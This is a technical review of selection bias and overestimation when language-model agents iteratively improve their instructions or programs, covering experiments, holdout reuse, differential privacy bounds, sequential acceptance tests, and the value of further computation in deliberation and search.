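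When the incumbent had already won on the same items, the gains from accepted changes were overstated by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. Lock-in would produce this difference, because the incumbent's luck on those items counts against each new candidate. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and it is unclear how many real improvements the loops missed. In rounds 11 to 20 of runs with 256 items, only 1.7% of candidates scored higher than the incumbent on the selection items, while 16% scored higher on the held-out items. But only 2.3% beat the incumbent on the held-out items by more than 1.8 points, roughly the standard error of that comparison, so many of the apparent missed improvements may be noise.

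### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then wrote down their design and five hypotheses before starting 336 new runs, but they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 had finished. They drew new held-out items and took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that n affected only the evaluation. They ran each combination of rule and number of items eight times in each of four settings. The table gives the results of the greedy loops in percentage points.

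| Model size and task | True gain with 16 items | True gain with 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The clearest result was that the final scores overstated held-out accuracy by less when there were more items. The excess fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256. This drop was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

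The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected more items to also raise the true gain, and they did on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. They also expected greedy loops with 16 items to make the model worse on Banking77, as an earlier exploratory study had suggested. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and it fell in four of the eight runs.

The last two hypotheses were that stricter acceptance rules would beat the greedy rule. One rule chose a candidate on half the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. Another was a Bayesian threshold, with a prior from earlier runs. Hu and Tang also ran a conventional significance test at the 5% level. These are the true gains with 16 items:

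| Acceptance rule | 1.5 billion, TREC | 7 billion, TREC | 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 1.5 billion, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| Confirm on the other half | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayesian threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Confirmation ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.

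Stricter rules did help with isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh items, the greedy rule lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision and the Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28, mainly because the threshold accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. In a full run on reused items, the incumbent's lucky score may already make it harder for a change to pass the greedy rule, and a stricter rule can block the large early improvements. On TREC with the larger model, the significance test accepted one change across eight runs, while the greedy rule accepted 19, of which only three were harmful.

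The study covers only instructions for three tasks that a program can mark automatically, and no model had more than 27 billion parameters. Agents that rewrite their own code may behave differently.

### Stronger starting points and prompt optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also ran their loops on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. With 16 items, reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 items, reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and true gains averaged 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of the eight runs behind each figure after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined tests as exploratory.

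They found the same problem in GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on failures. GEPA returns the instruction that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout the search. The table shows the average gains when each run could score about 1,000 answers.

| Task | Validation items | Gain on the validation items | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
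| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

These figures don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

More validation items made GEPA's scores more accurate but did not raise its true gains. When GEPA scored each instruction on 256 items instead of 16, it made only about a tenth as many reflections to search for better ones. MIPROv2, another optimizer, chose from nearly the same instructions at both sizes, and its true gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points with 16 items to 11.4 with 256. A larger test therefore improves the choice among given candidates, but an agent with a fixed budget may do as well by testing more candidates less accurately.

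### Scoring the start and the finish

An agent can measure its overall gain by scoring only the first and the current version on items it has never used for selection. Hu and Tang used 151 runs with 16 selection items to compare this method with two estimates that need no new items. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

| Estimate of the total gain | Extra answers to score | Average error | Typical error |
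|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection items | 0 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| Each accepted gain shrunk by the loop's own estimate of b | 0 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed the bias on average but not within each setting, because it can't detect an error that all candidates share. Testing on the 64 unused items took only a tenth as much work as scoring the candidates, but the resulting estimate is typically off by 5.7 points, nearly as much as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

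The loop's own score on reused items is sometimes more accurate than a score on unused items. With 256 selection items, the loop's score had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a score on 64 unused items. The loop's score was still too high by 1.8 points on average, but its random error was much smaller.

### The reusable holdout

If the agent keeps revising its program until the program's score on the unused items improves, it is using those items for selection too. Ordinary corrections for the number of candidates are then not enough, because the agent can use earlier scores to construct later candidates.

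For example, suppose an agent has 100 yes-or-no test questions and scores 100 rules that answer at random. The best rule gets about 62% right. The agent then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer of all the rules on each question. The majority answer is right on about 79% of the same questions but only 50% of new ones.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers questions about a holdout set while revealing little about it. The agent works freely with a separate training set. When it wants to check a score, Thresholdout does the following:

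1. It compares the score on the training set with the score on the holdout set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a budget B.
4. It stops answering when the budget is used up.

When an agent's training scores are accurate, it mostly learns only that they are. It gets new information about the holdout items when it has overfitted, and the budget B limits how often that can happen. For a given accuracy, the number of holdout items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and, when B is large, roughly with the square root of B. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of questions on which the agent has overfitted can grow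 only with the square of that size.

The guarantee requires far too much data for small loops. With the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with a 5% risk of failure and a budget of 10, requires about 17 million holdout items. Adding less noise might work well on a smaller set, but the guarantee would not apply.

### Privacy as a limit on bias

Thresholdout relies on differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect individuals in databases. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is small, no single item can influence the output much.

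This also limits overfitting. Suppose an agent uses such a procedure to choose a program from its test scores. Replacing one test item with a new one changes the probability of each choice by at most a factor of e^ε. After the replacement, the original item has had no influence on the choice, so the chosen program gets it right as often as it would any new item. The same holds for every test item, and therefore

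E[score of the chosen program] ≤ e^ε · E[its true accuracy].

If ε is 0.1 and the true accuracy is 60%, the average score is at most 66.3%.

Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, apply this idea to the downward bias that arises when an agent gives promising options more computation. They show that private data gathering bounds the bias and makes it possible to correct hypothesis tests run on the data. For an option whose results lie between 0 and 1, an argument like the one above gives

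e^(−ε)μ ≤ E[V] ≤ e^ε μ,

where ε now covers the whole sequence of decisions about what to sample. With μ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the average estimate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The bound holds whether the bias is upward or downward, so the agent doesn't have to work out which effect dominates. Neel and Roth also point to private sampling rules that perform nearly as well as the best possible ones.

An agent can make its choice differentially private by picking each option with probability proportional to exp(V/T), where V is the option's score and T is the temperature. Bakshi and colleagues use the same randomization to shorten their intervals. If V is an average over n items scored between 0 and 1, the privacy parameter ε is at most 2/(nT). With 100 items and T = 0.2, ε is at most 0.1, but an agent choosing between two options whose scores differ by 0.1 picks the higher one only 62% of the time.

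Repeated choices also weaken the protection. By the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 20 such choices give a total of 2. The bound then allows an average score more than seven times the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 60%, that limit is above 100% and restricts nothing. Privacy bounds are therefore most useful with many test items or few decisions.

### Testing each change before accepting it

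*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a sequential test for each change. The agent gives the incumbent and the candidate the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate for each remaining question. The stake grows by half if only the candidate is right and falls by half if only the incumbent is right. The agent accepts the change once the stake reaches 20.

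If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the agent keeps looking. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, but seven are not.

This limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so an agent that tests 100 worthless changes might accept five. It also assumes the questions are fresh for each candidate. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the agent picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses questions across rounds.

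ZayxShawn tried the test on small language models improving their own instructions. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence. On average, the greedy rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30–42% of these changes did not improve accuracy on separate items. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. For the largest model, average accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with the greedy rule. ZayxShawn considers this difference within the noise of five runs. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE.

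In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness, so their scores on the same questions could vary between rounds. As with fresh items, the greedy rule accepted many useless changes, 13 to 21 per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and stayed close to the starting accuracy.

Strict tests did less well in Hu and Tang's loops, probably because those loops contained several moderate improvements. ZayxShawn's experiments had either one very large improvement or none, which suits a cautious rule. When Hu and Tang replayed PACE on single decisions with 16 items, it gained 0.02 points per decision, while the greedy rule lost 0.47. PACE avoided that loss mostly by accepting almost nothing. With 128 items, PACE gained 0.43 points and the greedy rule gained 0.50.

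### Reporting a result after the search

PACE affects which changes an agent keeps. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead covers what to report once the search has ended. Its method, SIREN, scores a fixed shortlist of programs from the search on a separate pool of items. It splits the pool in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the programs and the other to calculate their weighted average score. It then averages the ten results and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

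Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 language models and two search methods. They compared each reported score with a reference value calculated from many more splits. The highest score on the shortlist exceeded the reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it.

However, the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives better programs little extra weight. At the setting used, a program that scores 10 points higher than another gets only 1.1 times the weight. SIREN therefore estimates close to the unweighted average score of the shortlist, although a developer would normally deploy the best program on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps for other methods reflect both estimation error and this difference between rules.

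One of their comparison methods helps separate the top program's real advantage over the weighted average from overestimation. It picks the top program on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits. In the case with the 3.1-point gap, the resulting score was 2.3 points above the reference, so most of the gap came from real advantage and only about 0.8 points from overestimation. Nearly all of the 1.0-point gap in the other case was overestimation.

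SIREN's guarantee applies only to a finished search, so a developer who resumes searching after a disappointing result needs a new evaluation pool for the next report.

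## Errors in estimating the value of further computation

Before each computation, a deliberating agent must decide whether the result is likely to improve its choice enough to justify the time and other resources the computation uses. J. E. Matheson pointed out in 1968 that this is itself a decision problem. Russell and Wefald applied the idea to game-playing programs in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. But an agent can only estimate a computation's value, and errors in these estimates can make it deliberate too long or stop too soon.

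### The value of one computation

Let mᵢ be option i's posterior mean now and mᵢ′ its posterior mean after the computation. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

E[max mᵢ′] − max mᵢ − c,

where c is its cost. The first two terms give the gross value. If the agent's posterior is correct, the gross value is never negative, because the agent could ignore the result, and it is positive only if the result might change the agent's choice. Russell and Wefald's full definition, which *Learning to select computations* adopts, also counts later computations. It takes the improvement from running this computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

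With two options, the one-step version has a simple formula. Suppose the leader's posterior mean is ahead by Δ, and the computation will change the difference by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent gains only if the runner-up overtakes the leader, and it then gains the margin. The gross value is therefore

σ · f(−Δ/σ), with f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density.

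If Δ and σ are both 1, the gross value is 0.083, so a computation that costs 0.05 is worth running. The table shows how errors in Δ or σ change the calculation.

| The agent's mistake | Δ it uses | σ it uses | Gross value it calculates | Decision at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | Compute |
| Expects too little change | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | Stop |
| Expects too much change | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | Compute |
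| Overrates the leader by 0.85 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.013 | Stop |
| Overrates the runner-up by 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.33 | Compute |

Halving σ divides the gross value by about 20, and doubling it multiplies the value by almost 5. An agent that overstates the value still makes the right decision here, but it would give up as much as 0.40 for a computation worth 0.083.

The agent has to predict σ before it sees the result. In the normal model, σ² is how much the computation will reduce the variance of the agent's beliefs about the difference. An agent that thinks it knows the difference well therefore expects to learn little. For example, if the variance of its beliefs is 2 and the computation measures the difference with an error variance of 2, σ is 1. An overconfident agent that puts the variance of its beliefs at 1 calculates a σ of 0.58 and a gross value of only 0.010, so it stops too early.

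Ignoring shared errors has the opposite effect. The program in the earlier example, whose simulations all rely on one evaluation function, has run 100 simulations and treats their errors as independent. It predicts that another 100 will change its estimate by about 3.0, but the correct figure is 1.6, because new simulations repeat the shared error. It will therefore tend to run too many simulations.

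An agent that is unsure of σ should average the computation's value over the possible values of σ instead of using a best guess. If σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the computation is worth 0.20, more than twice its value when σ is 1.

### How the optimizer's curse affects stopping

When three options are equally good and their estimates have standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, as the table shows. An agent that takes this estimate at face value thinks its top-ranked option is further ahead than it is. The optimizer's curse therefore gives the agent a reason to stop deliberating early, before it has checked the overestimate.

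However, an agent that doesn't shrink its estimates will usually misjudge σ too. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has evaluated two options once each and is considering evaluating the runner-up again, with the same accuracy.

| Gap between the two estimates | Gross value calculated without shrinkage | Correct gross value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.163 |
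| 1 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |

Without shrinkage, the agent uses a gap twice as large as the correct one, which lowers the value it calculates for further computation. But it also expects the new result to change its estimate by 0.71 instead of 0.41, which raises that value. The two errors roughly cancel at a gap of 1.2. An agent that ignores its prior therefore thinks too much about options that are nearly tied and too little about options that are well behind.

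### Values estimated by simulation

Most decisions have no such formula. The agent can instead imagine many possible results of the computation, estimate each option's posterior mean after each result, take the highest estimate for each result, and average these maximums. Errors in the estimates then make the computation look more valuable than it is, because of the optimizer's curse.

If these errors are independent and normal, with standard deviation e, the agent in effect replaces σ with √(σ² + 2e²). Suppose Δ is 1, and σ and e are both 0.5. The agent calculates a gross value of 0.053 for a computation worth 0.004, so it runs the computation even if the resources used are worth 0.05. Imagining more results does not reduce the bias, because it affects each one. The agent has to estimate the posterior means more accurately or use a double estimator, which tends to understate the computation's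 value.

### Computations that pay only together

The one-step formula assumes that the agent will act straight after the computation. This can make a useful line of thought look worthless, because it may take several results to change the agent's mind.

An agent that looks only one simulation ahead can stop deliberating too early. For example, an agent might have a familiar option that succeeds half the time and a new option whose success rate has a uniform prior. A success is worth 1, and each simulation of the new option reduces the agent's utility by 0.01. The first simulation fails, which lowers the new option's posterior mean to 1/3. A success in the next simulation would raise it only to 1/2, the same as the familiar option, so one more simulation has a gross value of zero. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/6, would raise it to 0.6. If the agent plans to run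 a second additional simulation only when the first succeeds, the plan has a gross value of 0.0167 and reduces utility by 0.0133 on average, so the agent should continue.

Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule can stop deliberation too early but never too late. If the rule favours another computation, so does the best policy, because the agent could always run that one computation and then stop. Russell and Wefald themselves call the one-step assumption untenable in general. Their Othello program, which relied on it, still soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function and examined significantly more positions.

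The problem is worse when each computation is noisy. Suppose the leading option is ahead by 1, the agent's uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 1, and each simulation measures the difference with an error whose standard deviation is 5.

| Simulations | Gross value of the batch | Gross value per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.00000001 | Less than 0.00000001 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
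| 25 | 0.025 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.0006 |

If each simulation costs 0.0005, a batch of 25 is worth twice its cost, but an agent that values simulations one at a time never runs any. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why. When there are finitely many options, each one worth considering is the best choice over a range of beliefs, and a little information usually leaves the agent's beliefs in the same range, so its choice doesn't change.

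For the same reason, *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* points out, an agent with many options that look identical at first often does better to ignore some of them than to examine all of them equally. Suppose the true values of 100 options have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent can run only 100 simulations, each with an error standard deviation of 5. If it simulates every option once, the option it chooses is worth 0.49 more on average than a random one. If it picks ten options arbitrarily and simulates each ten times, the option it chooses is worth 0.82 more.

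Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule that considers any number of further computations, but only on one option at a time. Its estimate of the value of computing lies between the one-step estimate and the true value, so it can still stop too early. In a test with 25 options, the blinkered rule had clearly lower regret, including a penalty for computation, than any other rule they tried. The one-step rule soon reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice.

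### Bandit rules and the limits of deliberation

Many programs choose their simulations with rules such as UCB1, which were designed for bandit problems. Hay and colleagues argue that these rules are poorly suited to choosing simulations. A gambler has a reason to avoid poor slot machines because each pull costs money, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore give too few simulations to moves that look bad, and they include no criterion for when to stop.

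Bandit rules of this kind also score each option without considering how its value compares with the alternatives. In an example from the same paper, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability. The agent also has a third option whose value it knows. If the third option is worth 0, learning the value of option 1 improves the choice by 0.25 on average, and learning the value of option 2 doesn't improve it. If the third option is worth 1, the average improvements are 0.25 and 0.375, so the agent should examine option 2 first.

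Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. In the example with the familiar option, learning the new option's success rate at the start would raise the value of the choice from 0.5 to 0.625 on average. If each simulation deducts 0.01, the best policy therefore runs at most 12.5 simulations on average. A separate result shows that it never runs more than 22 in any single run.

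Some problems have no such upper limit. Suppose the new option's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and each simulation lowers the agent's utility by 0.005. The best policy is to stop when successes and failures differ by two. If the counts are equal, they will be equal again after two more simulations with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print 1/3). About one run in 660 therefore lasts for at least 18 simulations and lowers utility by at least 0.09, more than the 0.083 that knowing the rate at the start was worth. The agent is still right to continue, because it can't recover the utility it has lost and the next simulations are as promising as the first ones were.

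Hay and colleagues had no prior for Go, so they used an upper bound on the value of further simulations and stopped when the bound fell below a threshold. The bound is very loose. If the leading move has won 60 of 100 simulated games and a rival has won 50 of 100, the bound for another simulation of the rival is 0.002 wins. This is thousands of times the value that the normal formula gives for a typical simulation in a large batch, even without shrinkage. A program that compared the bound with the real value of its computing time would simulate for far too long.

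Hay and colleagues instead set the threshold by playing test games. Their program also saved unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the same program using a bandit rule. This was the best result from several settings, so it is probably a little too high. But each setting's win rate came from 1,000 games and had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so selection explains little of the advantage.

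### The curse among computations

An agent usually has several computations to choose from. If it picks the one with the highest estimated value, the optimizer's curse applies to this choice as well as to its choice of action, so it will tend to overestimate the value of the computation it picks.

Suppose ten possible computations are each worth 0.02 but use resources worth 0.03, so the agent should stop. Its estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate averages 0.051, so the agent expects to gain 0.021 from a computation that will lose 0.01 on average. It stops only if all ten estimates are below 0.03, which happens 2.5% of the time.

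Overestimating the value of further computation makes the agent think too much, and the error grows with the number of computations it considers. The agent can shrink its estimates toward the average value of similar computations if it has recorded how much those computations improved its choices.

### Deciding how to decide

The agent could estimate these values more carefully, but that also takes computation. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that dividing limited deliberation among several options is NP-hard, even when evaluating each option is extremely simple. Every known method that solves all cases therefore needs an amount of computation that grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. An agent that insisted on the best way to deliberate might use more computation planning its deliberation than making the decision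 itself.

The agent might then deliberate about how much to plan, which starts a regress. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the person to work out the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

Lipman (1991) argues in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that a regress of decisions about how to decide need not prevent an agent from choosing. In his example, an agent can take $100 or an amount f(1) that is hard to calculate. Its options also include ways of calculating f(1) and, since it may not know which way is best, ways of choosing between them. Each round adds options and new uncertainty about them. Lipman proves that if this process goes on long enough, possibly beyond any finite number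 of rounds, it reaches a set of options that already contains every way to resolve the agent's uncertainty about that set. The agent then takes the option it perceives to be best. It doesn't have to work through the rounds itself, because the sequence is a tool for the theorist who models it.

Lipman's result makes it consistent to assume that a limited agent chooses the best procedure it can perceive. But the agent's perceptions can be inaccurate, so it can still overestimate the value of the procedure it picks.

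Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that limited agents face such problems, because the effort of solving each higher-level problem rises rapidly while the benefit soon diminishes. He also objects to judging an action rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. A rational policy for checking one's intuitions will still let some wrong answers through, so Thorstad wants to assess the policy and the answer separately.

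In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin discusses the regress while questioning whether optimizing makes an agent rational. Thorstad cites a 2000 result by Mongin in which the regress has a solution only if the agent's procedure returns the same action in every state of the world. Such a procedure ignores evidence, so it is rarely rational.

The regress matters less for a practical agent because the possible gains are limited. If ideal deliberation would improve a decision by 0.083 and a simple rule already improves it by 0.060, thinking about the rule can add at most 0.023. A designer can also work out a rule in advance and use it for many decisions, which spreads the computation across them.

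### When language models should stop generating answers

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, propose such a rule for best-of-N selection, so that a language model need not fix the number of answers in advance. They treat each answer as a box that costs c to open, as in the Pandora's Box problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. The model should stop when its best score reaches a threshold τ, defined by

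E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where v is the score of a new answer. At τ, another answer is expected to gain exactly what it costs. The one-step rule is optimal here because the best score never falls, so if another answer isn't worth its cost now, it never will be.

The distribution of scores for a new question is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues use an upper confidence limit for τ, which leads the model to generate extra answers while the estimate is uncertain. They also express scores relative to a high benchmark for each question, since the scales differ widely between questions. On two sets of prompts, their method matched the scores of ordinary best-of-N selection with 15–35% fewer answers.

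However, they measured success by the reward model's scores, and errors in those scores make further answers look too valuable. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half their variance is error, and generating each answer takes compute worth 0.05 units of true quality. A model that treats scores as true quality stops once an answer scores 1.26 standard deviations above average, which takes 9.6 answers on average. But only half of a score advantage is expected to be true quality, so the model should stop at 0.90, after an average of 5.5 answers.

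Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, study searches limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations. At each step, their method either develops an existing candidate or opens a new branch. It scores the new branch by sampling from the results already found under the same parent, adds an exploration bonus, and compares the total with that of the best existing branch. Fang and Wang call this a value-of-information decision, but the score estimates how good the branch's results will be on average, not how much they will improve the final choice. The method also compares one estimate with the highest of several, so noise tends to favour existing branches.

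In three runs per task, replacing GEPA's selection rule with the method raised accuracy from 58.6% to 64.9% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. It made almost no difference on HoVeR, a set of claims to check, where accuracy was 50.5% with the method and 50.3% without it. The method solved 19.1% of hard programming problems, compared with 18.1% for standard tree search.

### When the same signal has opposite meanings

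Many language-model agents search further when they are uncertain, on the assumption that uncertainty makes more computation worthwhile. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, using three small language models on six tasks. They measured uncertainty by token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The table shows how entropy correlated with the benefit of extra search on four of the tasks.

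| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions) | −0.33 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.12 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

A positive correlation means that search helped more when the model was uncertain. On FEVER, for example, uncertainty was a reason for Llama to search and for Phi not to. To explain the difference, Li and colleagues suggest that a model may be uncertain because it has several good actions to compare, in which case search helps, or because it lacks the information to judge them, in which case search can amplify its mistakes.

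They tested this explanation by changing how much evidence Qwen3 had on HotpotQA. Supplying the correct evidence raised the correlation from −0.04 to 0.31, as they predicted. But restricting the evidence also raised it, to 0.12, although the explanation implies that it should have fallen.

Extra search can have a negative gross value, which is impossible for an agent with a correct posterior. Li and colleagues attribute this to using the same model to propose actions and to evaluate them. Computation can also have side effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screen interface, notes that a tool may return information and carry out actions at the same time. Ignoring the information would not undo the actions.

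To learn when search helps, Li and colleagues had an agent search at randomly chosen steps, because an agent that searched only when uncertain would provide no data on what search does at other times. When the agent searched, they ran both the action that the search recommended and the agent's original action from the same saved state. They then fitted a simple rule to features such as entropy and the number of steps taken.

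The learned rule had the highest success rate in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Reversing the signs of its weights for Qwen3 lowered success by 37 points on HotpotQA and FEVER and 23 on WebShop, but by less than 3 on the other tasks. Even with the correct signs, the rule sometimes searched too much. On Plancraft, a planning task, Qwen3 succeeded 29.8% of the time without extra search and 23.3% with the learned rule.
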